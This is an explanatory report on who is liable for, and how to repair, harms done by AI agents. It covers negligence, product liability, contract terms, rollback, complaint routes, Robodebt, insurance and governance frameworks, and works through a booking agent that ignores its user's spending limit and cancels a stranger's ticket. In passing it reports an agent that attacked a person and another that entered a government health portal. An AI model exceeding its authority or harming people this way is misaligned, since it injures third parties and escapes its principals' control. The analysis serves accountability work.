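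### Negligence

In ordinary negligence, as in negligent misstatement, the claimant must prove a duty of care, carelessness and a resulting loss of a foreseeable kind. Ordinary negligence does not require a false statement or reliance on one.

Courts do not require the defendant to have foreseen exactly what happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion, and was badly burned. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held that the boy could recover because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable. Matthias's lift manufacturer would gain little by arguing that it could not predict this particular delay.

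To decide whether somebody was careless, courts compare the risk with the burden of reducing it. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a check on passenger names would cost the supplier of Ana's agent $50,000 a year, and that without it the agent wrongly cancels 200 tickets a year at an average cost of $750. The expected harm is $150,000 a year, so the supplier should have built the check.

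Ben will struggle to prove these figures. The test results and error reports belong to the supplier, and AI agents are too new for anyone to be sure what a careful developer does. If one company's model, another's software and the airline's website together caused the mistaken cancellation of his ticket, each company may deny that its part was decisive.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they would also have presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

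Ben has a further problem in common-law countries such as England and the United States. Courts there are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, when the defendant has neither injured the claimant nor damaged his property. Ben lost only money and a seat. Even if he showed that the supplier was careless, that its carelessness caused his loss and that it should have foreseen that loss, his claim could still fail because the supplier owed him no duty to protect his finances.

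### Product liability

Under strict product liability, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it goes on sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This is almost a direct answer to Matthias. The lift's manufacturer chose to sell a machine that would change its own settings, so the manufacturer bears the risk of how they change.

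The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, but the claimant shows that there probably was one, the court can presume the defect, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers only products that go on the market or into service after that date, so the previous rules from 1985 still apply to older ones. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which may matter for agents that people build with frameworks such as OpenClaw.

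This kind of liability is still hard to apply to AI agents in two ways. The first is that it can be unclear what counts as a defect. A kettle that gives its owner an electric shock is defective, but it is less clear whether an agent that handles 9,999 bookings properly and ruins one is too. Courts will have to decide how low an error rate the public is entitled to expect, and comparing the agent with careful human travel agents would be a sensible start.

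The directive also limits the kinds of damage it covers. It includes death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally, but not purely financial loss. Someone may therefore have a claim under the directive if an AI agent deletes her family photographs, but not if it wastes her airfare.

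American courts generally apply a similar limit, but they disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, but only over the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed.

### "The AI did it"

Since 1 January 2026, a Californian statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The statute rules out the kind of argument that the tribunal in *Moffatt* called remarkable.

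AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable without fault, and it expressly lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The supplier of Ana's agent can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the cancellation. Courts were unlikely to accept the first argument even without the statute, and they will still decide the second under the ordinary law of negligence.

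*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a system's provider can be directly liable for decisions its customers delegated to it. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them turned him down. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. American employment law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not going to employ him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, because they had delegated the traditional task of rejecting applicants to it. She wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws". In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

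Neither ruling found that Workday's software had discriminated. But the theory matters for AI agents because it treats Workday, not its program, as the legal agent. The company can have duties and pay damages, and the employers don't escape liability by delegating. The argument relies on the wording of anti-discrimination statutes, which treat an employer's agents as employers, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a case about a cancelled flight.

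Congress has not passed a comparable rule for AI agents. In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, but it creates no rights for people like Ben unless Congress passes it.

### Terms that make the customer responsible

Providers often try to settle in advance who is responsible. Their terms may make the customer "solely responsible" for what an AI agent does, and may also require her to reimburse the provider if someone else sues it.

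Burgess (2026), a computer scientist, defends roughly this arrangement on theoretical grounds in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from Promise Theory, which models systems whose parts make their own decisions. Its basic rule is that no part can promise anything on behalf of another. He concludes that whoever receives a service is responsible for deciding to accept it. The software that runs an AI agent doesn't have to act on the language model's output, and the user doesn't have to use the agent. Burgess therefore gives an agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, and its user the final responsibility for having used the whole chain of services. Terms of use then pass the responsibility for safe use to the customer, except for serious bugs.

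This argument is more persuasive for a bank that tests an agent for six months before using it than for Ana. She was free to reject the agent, but she could not inspect how it selected passengers. Burgess acknowledges that users often accept terms "with only half a thought" and that negligent policies can shift the balance of blame. Given both points, his principle supports much less of the terms.

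Legally, the effect of such terms depends on who is objecting to them:

- **A business customer** will usually have to live with them, though courts in some countries strike out unreasonable ones. A large customer can negotiate.
- **A consumer** has more protection. In Britain, for example, a trader that supplies a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill and cannot escape this duty through its terms. The EU's Product Liability Directive similarly prevents manufacturers from contracting out of what they owe to injured people.
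- **A third party** such as Ben never agreed to the terms, so they can't take away any claim that he has against the provider.

If Ben won a claim against the provider, a valid clause requiring the customer to reimburse the provider would let it recover the money from Ana. The company that controlled the design would then have no financial reason to improve it. At least when the customer is a consumer, courts should be very reluctant to enforce such a clause if the provider's own carelessness caused the loss.

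### Should an AI agent be liable itself?

If there is no other suitable defendant, perhaps the AI agent could be one. Companies aren't human either, but they can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could make good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not propose it. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons.

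The main objection to holding an AI agent itself liable is practical. A company that loses a lawsuit pays from its own funds, and its directors and shareholders have reasons to avoid another. An AI agent owns nothing, and nobody loses anything when it "goes bankrupt". If legislators required its supplier to fund or insure it, the supplier would be the one paying, and it would be simpler to make the supplier liable. Worse, the agent's fund might limit what victims can recover, because a company could put a small sum into each of its agents and keep the profits out of reach.

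Maritime law uses the idea more narrowly, allowing a claimant in some disputes to sue a ship itself and have it seized, which is useful when the owner is abroad or hard to identify. But a ship is valuable and can be in only one harbour, whereas an operator can copy an AI agent in seconds, so seizing one copy would achieve nothing. The comparison would work better for an agent that controls a deposit or a cryptocurrency wallet, because a court might be able to seize the money even if nobody could find the owner of an agent such as MJ Rathbun.

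Burgess imagines the law treating an AI agent first as an artefact, later as a minor and eventually as a responsible individual. Treating an agent as a minor would do little for victims. In common-law countries, children can be liable for some of the harm they cause but rarely have any money, and parents are generally liable only for their own carelessness. Burgess also assumes that AI agents will mature as children do but, unlike a child, an agent belongs to a company that can alter its character in the next update.

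A more modest proposal is to give AI agents legal duties but no rights or property. Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law could impose such duties, and that developers should design agents to refuse instructions to break the law. This would solve the technical problem with vicarious liability, because an agent could breach a duty and its deployer could then be liable. It would also give engineers a standard to test against. Duties alone would not compensate anyone, so the proposal makes sense only alongside a rule about which company pays.

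### Ana's and Ben's losses

Ana's best claim is under her contract with the company that supplied her agent. A travel agent that misread the fare rules and ignored her spending limit would have failed to use reasonable care, and there is no good reason to expect less of a company that uses software. The contract also helps her avoid the rule against recovering purely financial loss, which mainly affects people who have no contract with the defendant. A term that made her "solely responsible" would probably fail in Britain if she were a consumer, but it might defeat her claim in a country with weaker consumer law.

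If she has ratified the purchase, she may have given up that claim. Product liability won't help her in either case, because the agent caused only financial loss.

Ben's contract is with the airline, not the supplier. If he booked for himself, the cancellation should not bind him, so the airline still owed him a seat. It has to compensate him even if it behaved impeccably, because liability for breaking a contract doesn't normally depend on fault. Ben doesn't have to prove why the agent acted as it did. The airline can then try to recover the money from Ana or the supplier, and it has the records and lawyers to do so.

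If he had let Ana manage a joint booking, the airline could argue that it was entitled to trust her login. He would then have to claim against Ana, who may not have known that her agent could reach his ticket, or against the supplier, which probably had no duty to protect him from financial loss. Because of this gap in the law of damages, he might bear the whole $750 himself, even though the supplier was to blame for leaving out a check that would have cost $50,000 and that any sensible company would have built.

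## Putting things right after an AI agent's error

Repairing a wrong usually involves more than paying money. Suppose the supplier of Ana's agent pays Ben his $750, even if the law does not require it to. Ben has his money back, but nobody has told him that he should not have lost his seat, and the agent could cancel another stranger's ticket next week.

### What each remedy does

In *Accountability for Children's Rights*, a UNICEF working paper, Gibbons (2015) writes that accountability needs remedies or sanctions, so that failures have consequences. Cranefield and Oren report that she distinguishes four remedies: redress, compensation, sanction and a guarantee of non-repetition. The table also includes apology.

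| Remedy | What it does that the others can't | For Ben | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redress | Gives the person what they were entitled to, and not just its price | A seat on his flight or a similar one | The airline, whose software could do it automatically |
| Compensation | Makes up, in part, for what nobody can give back | $750, and perhaps something for a day's delay | Somebody with money, and a court if they refuse |
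| Sanction | Makes the wrong costly for whoever committed it | A fine on the supplier | A regulator, a court or an employer |
| Guarantee of non-repetition | Protects people who haven't yet suffered the harm | A check on passenger names | The supplier's engineers, and an outsider to confirm the change |
| Apology | Acknowledges to the victim that what happened was wrong | A letter from somebody who can speak for the company | A person, or an organisation through a person |

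Software can carry out redress and much of the work of prevention. The other three remedies need a person or an institution, because they depend on money, legal power or the standing to accept responsibility.

One remedy rarely makes up for the lack of another. A supplier that pays Ben but leaves the agent unchanged is in effect treating compensation as a fee for cancelling strangers' tickets. If it fixes the agent but pays Ben nothing, he bears the loss that revealed the fault.

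Other lists differ slightly. The African Committee of Experts on the Rights and Welfare of the Child, a treaty body that hears complaints against states, defines reparation in its *Guidelines on Reparations* (2026) as restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition. Rehabilitation includes medical and psychological care, and satisfaction includes public acknowledgement. The definition leaves out sanctions, which do not repair the harm to the victim.

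The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker explains in *Moral Repair* (2006) why acknowledgement matters. She argues that a wrong damages the victim's trust that other people accept the same standards, and the hope that they will keep to them. Victims therefore have a claim to validation, meaning that others recognise that the act happened and was wrong. Walker opens the book with a character from an Ariel Dorfman play, a woman who survived torture by agents of a former military regime. Her husband is about to lead an official inquiry, but it will not hear her case because it will examine only those that ended in death.

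Walker's account also covers small wrongs. In a review of her book, Wilburn (2007) quotes her view that repairing such damage is "an unavoidable human task", since people will always fail one another. Walker allows the community to provide some of this validation when the wrongdoer can't or won't. This is useful when an AI agent makes an error, because there may be no individual wrongdoer. The supplier can tell Ben that he was entitled to keep his seat even if nobody intended to take it.

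### Can an AI system apologise?

AI agents do write apologies. According to Shambaugh, the agent MJ Rathbun posted one after its attack on him, then kept proposing code changes to other projects.

In a full apology, the wrongdoer says accurately what happened, accepts responsibility, expresses regret, promises to change and offers to make amends. Ana's agent could offer to make amends if it had permission to rebook Ben. It could also describe what happened, though somebody would have to check the description. It can't accept responsibility in a way that has any consequences for it. Nobody can reliably tell whether a language model feels regret, and a company can instruct one to express regret whatever the facts.

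An agent can sometimes keep a promise not to repeat an error. If it has a memory file, it could write itself a rule never to cancel a ticket for a passenger the user hasn't named, and following that rule on later trips would be a real improvement. But the supplier could delete the file or replace the model, and other customers' agents would never receive the rule. Ben can therefore rely on the promise only if the supplier guarantees it.

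An apology is arguably partly a social ritual that can work without any feeling behind it. Passengers know that a recorded apology for a late train feels nothing, but they understand it as the railway's apology because the railway chose to play it. An AI agent can deliver an apology in the same way if the company has decided to make one and will act on it. Without that decision, the agent has only produced polite text. OpenAI's apology after one of its agents entered an Australian government health portal at least came from an organisation that could change its own conduct.

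Companies often avoid apologising because they fear that a court will treat an apology as an admission. Some legislatures have removed this risk. Since 2006, British Columbia has barred courts from using an apology as evidence of fault. Moffatt brought the claim over the chatbot's false answer there, so Air Canada could have apologised without weakening its case.

### How software undoes an act

Programmers have three main ways to undo a change. They can restore a **snapshot**, a saved copy of a file or a whole system. With **version control**, they keep a history of changes and can reverse one while leaving later ones in place. If an act has already affected someone else's system, they need a **compensating transaction**, a later step that offsets the earlier one without erasing it. For example, a bank that credits the wrong account then debits the same amount from it, and both transactions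 stay on the statement.

Restoring an agent to an earlier snapshot does little to help the people its error affected. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has in its context from the changes it has made to the world. Engineers can always delete the last few steps from the context. But if the agent cancelled Ben's ticket in those steps, the ticket would still be cancelled, and the agent would have no record of cancelling it.

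*Mnemosyne* (2026) similarly warns that returning to a checkpoint doesn't reverse outside effects, so the system must also take compensating actions. It also requires that a repair not delete or obscure the evidence that prompted it. This rule would matter to Ben because an airline that only restored yesterday's database might give him back his seat but lose the record of who took it away.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply compensating transactions to an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car. The idea goes back to a 1987 paper on databases, which called a chain of such steps a saga. Their system works as follows:

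1. Developers pair each tool with another that offsets it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". If they haven't, a language model looks for a pair.
2. Software outside the agent logs every request and result, including the booking references.
3. If the car booking fails, the software tries again and then looks for an alternative.
4. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and cancels the hotel and the flight.
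5. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent doesn't, for instance, charge a fee for a change that never went through.

The agent therefore doesn't have to remember what it did or work out how to reverse it. Perera and colleagues report that their method was at least 1.5 to 8 times better, in both time and use of the language model, than recovery methods that rely on the model. Those figures don't measure how much of their money customers would get back.

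The system also makes the risky assumption that an act had no side effects if it finds no tool to offset it. This is wrong for a non-refundable ticket, where the purchase is serious because it cannot be undone. The system normally starts working when something fails, but the airline accepted every request that Ana's agent sent. Developers can add prompts that look for mistakes of meaning, but these rely on a language model to detect that cancelling two tickets was wrong.

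### Reversible, compensable and irreversible acts

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' acts by how far somebody can put them right. Leaving aside acts that change nothing, the main distinctions are these:

| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Somebody has a full record of the earlier state and can restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | An agent overwrites a private draft, and its user restores the saved version |
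| Compensable | A further step leads to an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | An agent books the wrong hotel, and the user cancels for a $30 fee |
| Irreversible | No later step can recall the effect or make up for it | An agent emails a patient's diagnosis to her employer |

They put acts in a separate class, between compensable and irreversible, if fixing them takes outside help or unlimited effort. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) adds acts that somebody can pause, such as a payment a bank holds for a day.

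An act's class can change over time. The airline can reverse the cancellation of Ben's ticket while his seat is free. Once someone else has bought it, the airline can only put him on another flight or pay him. If he then misses his sister's wedding, the airline cannot undo that, even by paying him.

The class can also depend on small technical details. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. A rule that treats "close tab" as safe would therefore be wrong in some browsers.

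Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use and labelled 333 as having no effect. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 fully restorable. They drafted these ratings with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI suggestions, 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. The exact proportions are therefore doubtful, but the review gives no reason to think the draft exaggerated the danger overall.

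Their experiments also show that restoring the original state can be the wrong goal. An agent edited a file, and then a colleague edited a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the snapshot from before the agent's edit removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. A program that compared the original, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit. If both had changed the same line, the program left the decision to a person. Similarly, deleting a database table the agent had created deleted a row somebody had added later.

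If the airline's staff restored the copy of the database from 14:02, just before the agent cancelled Ben's ticket, they would erase every booking other customers had made since. Instead, they have to reverse only that cancellation and check who has the seat now. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's work may require coordinating with other agents that are changing the same data.

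### How well AI agents recover

Few researchers have built ways for agents to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works about agents with lasting memory and found a rollback mechanism in 27. Methods that reverse an outside effect, such as a payment, were rarer still. *POLAR* (2026) describes one exception, STRATUS, in which a separate "undo agent" keeps a list of recent actions and reverses a batch of changes if the batch makes a measured problem worse.

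An agent also has to know what it has done before it can correct a mistake. Suppose it pays a bill, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If it pays again, its user may pay twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 12 office tasks, including wire transfers and subscription renewals. Each trial was run twice, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. Two small Llama models completed about 84% of the normal runs. When agents simply tried again after the fault, 53% of all trials produced a duplicate effect, and the agents recovered in 43% of the trials whose normal run had succeeded. With the same method, the more capable commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in only 21% and 22% of such trials.

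The best remedy was to change the services that receive the agent's requests. If each request carries a unique reference, the receiving service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. When Sah and colleagues gave all the services this ability, the commercial models recovered in 97% of the trials and caused no duplicates. A bank or an airline can therefore do more to prevent double charges than a company that tries to make its agent more careful.

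In four tasks where a change broke off halfway, neither simple retries nor unique references ever led to a recovery. Agents that checked the state of the system first recovered in 26% of trials, but all the recoveries were in one task. All these tests involve technical faults and leave out snapshots and compensating transactions, so they can't show how well an agent would reverse its own mistake.

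### What would restore Ana's and Ben's $1,400

Ana's $850 ticket put her $650 over her limit, and Ben paid $750 for his replacement. Together they have lost $1,400.

| Remedy | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback, while both old seats are free | Gets her old ticket and her $850 back, but no longer flies on Friday | Keeps his seat and never has to spend the $750 |
| Refund, after the airline has resold the seats | Gets $650 and keeps the Friday flight | Gets $750, but not the time he lost |
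| Explanation | Learns that the agent misread the fare rules and ignored her limit | Learns which program cancelled his ticket, and for whom |

Ana has to choose between the first two remedies. If the airline restores her old ticket and refunds the $850, she has lost nothing and has no claim to another $650. Refunding the $650 instead makes sense only if she still wants to fly on Friday. If she would never have agreed to give up the old ticket for an $850 one, rollback respects her choice better.

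An explanation restores none of the $1,400, but the other remedies may depend on it.

Rolling back the cancellation is by far the cheapest remedy, because giving back an empty seat costs the airline almost nothing. A text message to Ben at 14:03 could have saved him $750, but if he first hears about the cancellation at check-in, it is probably too late to roll it back.

### A complaint route for third parties

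Ana can see her agent's messages and complain to the company that supplies it. Ben has no account with that company. Shi and DiFranzo use almost the same case, a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel, and set out what an affected outsider needs. Only one of the 63 documents they audited clearly described a way to challenge an act. For Ben, a workable route would have five parts:

- **Notice.** The airline tells him at once that an AI agent has cancelled his ticket. Telling Ana is not enough.
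- **An identifier.** The notice gives a reference number that the airline and the supplier both keep, so that neither can claim to have no record of the event.
- **A place to complain.** He can use it without an account or access to Ana's private messages.
- **A reviewer with power.** Somebody can give him a seat or pay him, and examines the airline's records as well as the agent's summary.
- **A deadline.** The reviewer must answer while the answer is still useful, and the companies must keep the evidence until then.

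Researchers call this possibility of challenge and review contestability. Alfrink and colleagues, whose work Shi and DiFranzo discuss, treat it as something to build into a system from design to daily use, rather than a complaint form added at the end. Kaminski and Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), look at existing procedures for disputing private companies' decisions, such as American rules on credit-card errors. A cardholder has 60 days to report an error. The card company must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. It can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

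That last rule is especially valuable because it removes the company's reason to delay. An equivalent rule for Ben would require the airline to hold his seat, or give him another, until it had decided the complaint.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not binding law. They have three pillars: the state's duty to protect people, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and access to remedy. Under the remedy pillar, as UNICEF's *Children's rights in remediation* summarises it, a complaints procedure should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent and compatible with human rights, and it should help the company learn. A company that runs the procedure itself should do so through dialogue with the people affected.

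The criteria are a good test here, even though a cancelled flight will rarely violate a human right. A complaint form that only account holders can open would fail on accessibility. A support team that can apologise but not pay would struggle to meet the legitimacy criterion. The official commentary also warns against letting a company alone decide a complaint about itself. If Ben and the supplier can't agree, an independent body should decide.

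### Robodebt

A complaint route can work for individuals and still leave a faulty system running. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear example, although it used ordinary automation, not AI.

From 2015 the welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, it often spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned $13,000 in six months of work, then honestly claimed benefits for six months when she had no work. Averaging made it look as if she had earned $500 every fortnight, including while she was on benefits. The agency demanded money back from people like her unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

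Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in five cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and kept using the method on everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the agency reduced her debt to zero, so the court never ruled on the method. Each complainant got redress, but the government gave no guarantee of non-repetition. It did not concede in court that a debt of this kind was unlawful until November 2019, in a case that Deanna Amato had brought.

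Justice Bernard Murphy later put the unlawful claims at no less than A$1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each on average. The repair took years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | The government announces refunds, which it first estimates at A$721 million |
| June 2021 | Murphy approves a settlement that adds A$112 million to the refunds |
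| July 2023 | A Royal Commission reports that the scheme was "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal" |
| September 2024 | A public-service inquiry finds that 12 current and former officials broke the code of conduct 97 times |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay a further A$475 million in compensation |

The money was easy to refund because the agency knew how much it had taken from each person, but refunds could not repair all the harm. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

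The inquiry also led to more compensation for the victims. Their lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission about what officials had known to reopen the 2021 settlement.

Finding everyone harmed by an AI agent's errors could be harder than it was with Robodebt, which applied the same formula to everyone. Officials could search their records for every debt that relied on that formula. An agent may make different mistakes for different users, so its supplier might have to examine thousands of logs of its actions to find the people affected.

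### What insurance covers

The Australian government could afford to pay the claims against it. A fraction of those claims might bankrupt a small company that supplies AI agents, so the people harmed may depend on the company's insurance for compensation.

General liability insurance covers injury, damage to property and some other wrongs, such as defamation. It doesn't normally cover purely financial losses like Ben's. Many American insurers use standard wording from Verisk, which since January 2026 has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. One version excludes injury, property damage and defamation, while a narrower one leaves cover for injury and property damage in place.

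Professional liability insurance fits Ana's claim better, because it covers financial losses caused by faulty services or software. But in 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced what it called an "absolute" AI exclusion for this kind of policy and for company directors' insurance. Many older policies don't mention AI, which leaves the parties to argue over the general wording.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay damages and legal costs if an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy might cover a tool whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, but it probably would not cover an agent that ruins one booking in 10,000 if its tests predicted that error rate.

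Liability insurance also pays only what the insured company legally owes. If the supplier has no duty to protect Ben from financial loss, its insurer has nothing to pay him. His own travel insurance is unlikely to help, because such policies usually cover only listed events, such as illness, and not errors by somebody else's AI agent.

The supplier could close this gap by promising to pay anyone whose booking its agent wrongly cancels, regardless of who was at fault. On the figures assumed earlier, the promise would cost three times as much a year as the check that would have protected Ben, so the supplier would have a good reason to build the check.

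## What Responsible AI frameworks require and what they leave out

No law requires the supplier of Ana's agent to make such a promise. If the supplier still wants to prevent this kind of harm, it will probably adopt a Responsible AI framework. "Responsible AI" is the usual name for the policies and procedures that organisations use to keep their AI systems safe, fair and lawful.

In practice, the supplier would publish principles, such as fairness and transparency. Before launch, its staff would carry out an impact assessment, listing the people the agent could affect and how it could harm them. They would also document how the agent works, how they tested it and where it is weak. The supplier would name an owner for the system, who has to approve major changes. It would also manage risk, usually with a register of what could go wrong, how likely and how serious each problem is, and who has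 to deal with it.

If the staff did this well, the register would include the risk that the agent cancels a ticket for somebody its user never named. The owner might then pay for a check on passenger names, and Ben would keep his seat. The best argument for Responsible AI is that it can prevent harm, whereas lawsuits and complaints start only afterwards. But the register is an internal document, and Ben can't use it to get his seat back if the check fails.

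### Five frameworks

Organisations can choose among many frameworks. Five of the most important differ in legal force and purpose:

- **The OECD AI Principles** date from 2019, and governments revised them in 2024. They include a principle on accountability. They bind nobody, but more than 40 governments have endorsed them, so they are a good guide to what most countries accept.
- **NIST's AI Risk Management Framework** (2023) is voluntary American guidance. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, and it pays more attention than most such guidance to communities outside the organisation.
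- **ISO/IEC 42001** (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its main strength is that a company can have an outside auditor certify that it complies.
- **The EU AI Act** (2024) is the only one of the five that is law. For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, appoint overseers and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Regulators can fine either of them.
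- **Singapore's framework**, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is voluntary guidance from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It is the only one of the five written specifically for AI agents.

The table puts three questions to each of them.

| Framework | Who may authorise an act? | Who answers to whom? | Who repairs the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | No specific rule | "AI actors should be accountable", but the principle names no forum | Somebody must be able to ensure that harmful systems are "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned" |
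| NIST | The organisation decides whether "development or deployment should proceed" | Executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" | The organisation, which should also let affected communities "appeal system outcomes" |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Top management assigns "responsibilities and authorities" to staff | Staff answer to management, and an auditor may check the procedures | The organisation must correct failures and "deal with the consequences" |
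| EU AI Act | The deployer chooses overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" | Providers and deployers answer to regulators, to whom anyone "may submit complaints" | The provider must take "necessary corrective actions" on the system |
| IMDA | The organisation limits the agent, and people approve acts at "significant checkpoints" | "Humans must remain accountable", with duties divided among staff and vendors | None of its four main areas concerns redress |

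On authorisation, the first four frameworks mostly cover whether an organisation may build or use a system and who supervises it. A manager can follow NIST's framework carefully when approving the launch of Ana's agent without deciding whether the agent may cancel a particular ticket.

IMDA does better here because it distinguishes what an agent can do from how freely it decides what to do, and organisations can restrict both. An agent that can only read bookings can do little damage, even if nobody supervises it. *Singapore's Framework For Agentic AI Systems* (Kok, 2026) gives the example of limiting an agent's freedom by making it follow a fixed procedure instead of planning every step itself. IMDA also wants people to approve high-stakes or irreversible acts, and organisations to check that this approval remains effective, for instance by monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent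 and how quickly they respond. These are sensible responses to the evidence on approval fatigue. However, such checkpoints depend on how serious an act is, so they would not stop Ana from approving the cancellation of Ben's ticket.

The five frameworks differ more on answerability. The OECD wants organisations to keep records that allow "responses to inquiry", but doesn't specify who may inquire. An ISO auditor comes from outside the company, but she examines the company's procedures, and the company pays her. Her certificate can show that the company has a process for handling reports of harm, but not that it handled Ben's report well. Only the EU Act provides a forum in Bovens's full sense, since a regulator can demand documents, judge the company and impose a penalty.

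The OECD uses "repaired" to refer to the AI system, not to harm done to a person. The EU Act's corrective actions similarly include fixing, disabling or recalling the system. These measures protect future passengers but don't help Ben. NIST's recommendation on appeals could help him more, but it appears in the part of the framework about measuring risk, where appeals are treated as information for evaluating the system. It sets no deadline and doesn't require an independent reviewer or a remedy. The EU Act requires some deployers, including public bodies and companies that assess creditworthiness, to plan for complaints before they use a high-risk system. A company that supplies a flight-booking agent would not normally be among them.

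### An audit of 63 documents about AI agents

Frameworks set out what organisations should do. In August 2026, Shi and DiFranzo published an audit of what public documents about AI agents actually explain. They examined 46 research papers and 17 other documents, including technical documentation, engineering notes and three governance frameworks. Their method follows a single act through seven stages:

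| Stage | Question | What the document had to describe | Clear in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the act, and within what limits? | Explicit limits on the agent's authority | 17 of 63 |
| Action | Which step changed something? | The tools or systems through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to its effect? | A history or record of events, and not just the final output | 37 |
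| Checkpoint | Where could somebody still have stopped it? | A pause or review before a consequential act | 6 |
| Validation | What independent evidence checks the act? | A checker separate from the agent, or one with different evidence | 4 |
| Recovery | How can somebody repair the effect? | A way to undo, offset, pause or otherwise repair an outside effect | 2 |
| Contestation | How can an affected person obtain a review? | A way to challenge the act and obtain a review or remedy | 1 |

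They coded each function as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. A promise to keep a "human in the loop" counted only as partial if the document didn't say when the person would step in and for which acts. Asking the same model to check its own work did not automatically count as independent validation, and retrying a failed task did not count as recovery. A feedback form did not count as a way to contest an act unless the document described how somebody would review the complaint.

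Few documents ignored these matters, but 38 described recovery only partially and 28 described contestation only partially. They typically mentioned rollback without explaining which effects it could undo, or feedback without explaining who would respond to it. Thirty documents clearly recognised that agents affect third parties, but only one clearly described a way to contest an act, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not about an agent in use.

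Shi and DiFranzo argue that the features for each stage have to connect to the same act. An airline might keep an excellent record of the cancellation and run a good complaints desk, but if Ben never receives a reference number, the desk may be unable to find the record. This requirement is a useful addition to the frameworks because a company could follow most of them by setting up each procedure separately.

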